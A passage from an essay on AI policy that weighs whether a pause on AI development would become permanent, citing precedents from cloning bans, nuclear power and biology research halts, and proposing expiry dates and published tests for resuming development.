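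The historical evidence is mixed. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* cites the bans on human cloning and on heritable gene editing in human embryos, which it is unclear whether governments will ever lift. But few people badly want to clone a human being, while companies and governments have strong reasons to want better AI. Nuclear power is a more worrying precedent because it was already useful. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste, and the ban was still in force nearly 50 years later.

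Pauses in biology have ended, though sometimes later than planned. In January 2012, scientists announced a 60-day halt to experiments that could make bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and it lasted a year. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some research that could make influenza and related threats more dangerous, then resumed funding three years later. AI has also recovered from two winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s, although each recovery took years.

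On balance, a pause seems more likely to be extended for a long time than to become permanent. People who raise the futility objection have particular reason to agree, because they assume that somebody will always want to build the AI and will find a way, which would make a permanent pause unlikely.

An AI pause should avoid the flaws of the California law, which had no end date and whose condition for ending depended on a federal agency that had no duty to meet it. The pause could instead expire after a year or two unless governments voted to renew it. It could also include published tests for resuming development and money for the research needed to pass them. But automatic expiry could restart development before anyone knew how to make it safe. Renewal should therefore be easy while the tests show serious danger, and harder once developers start passing them.
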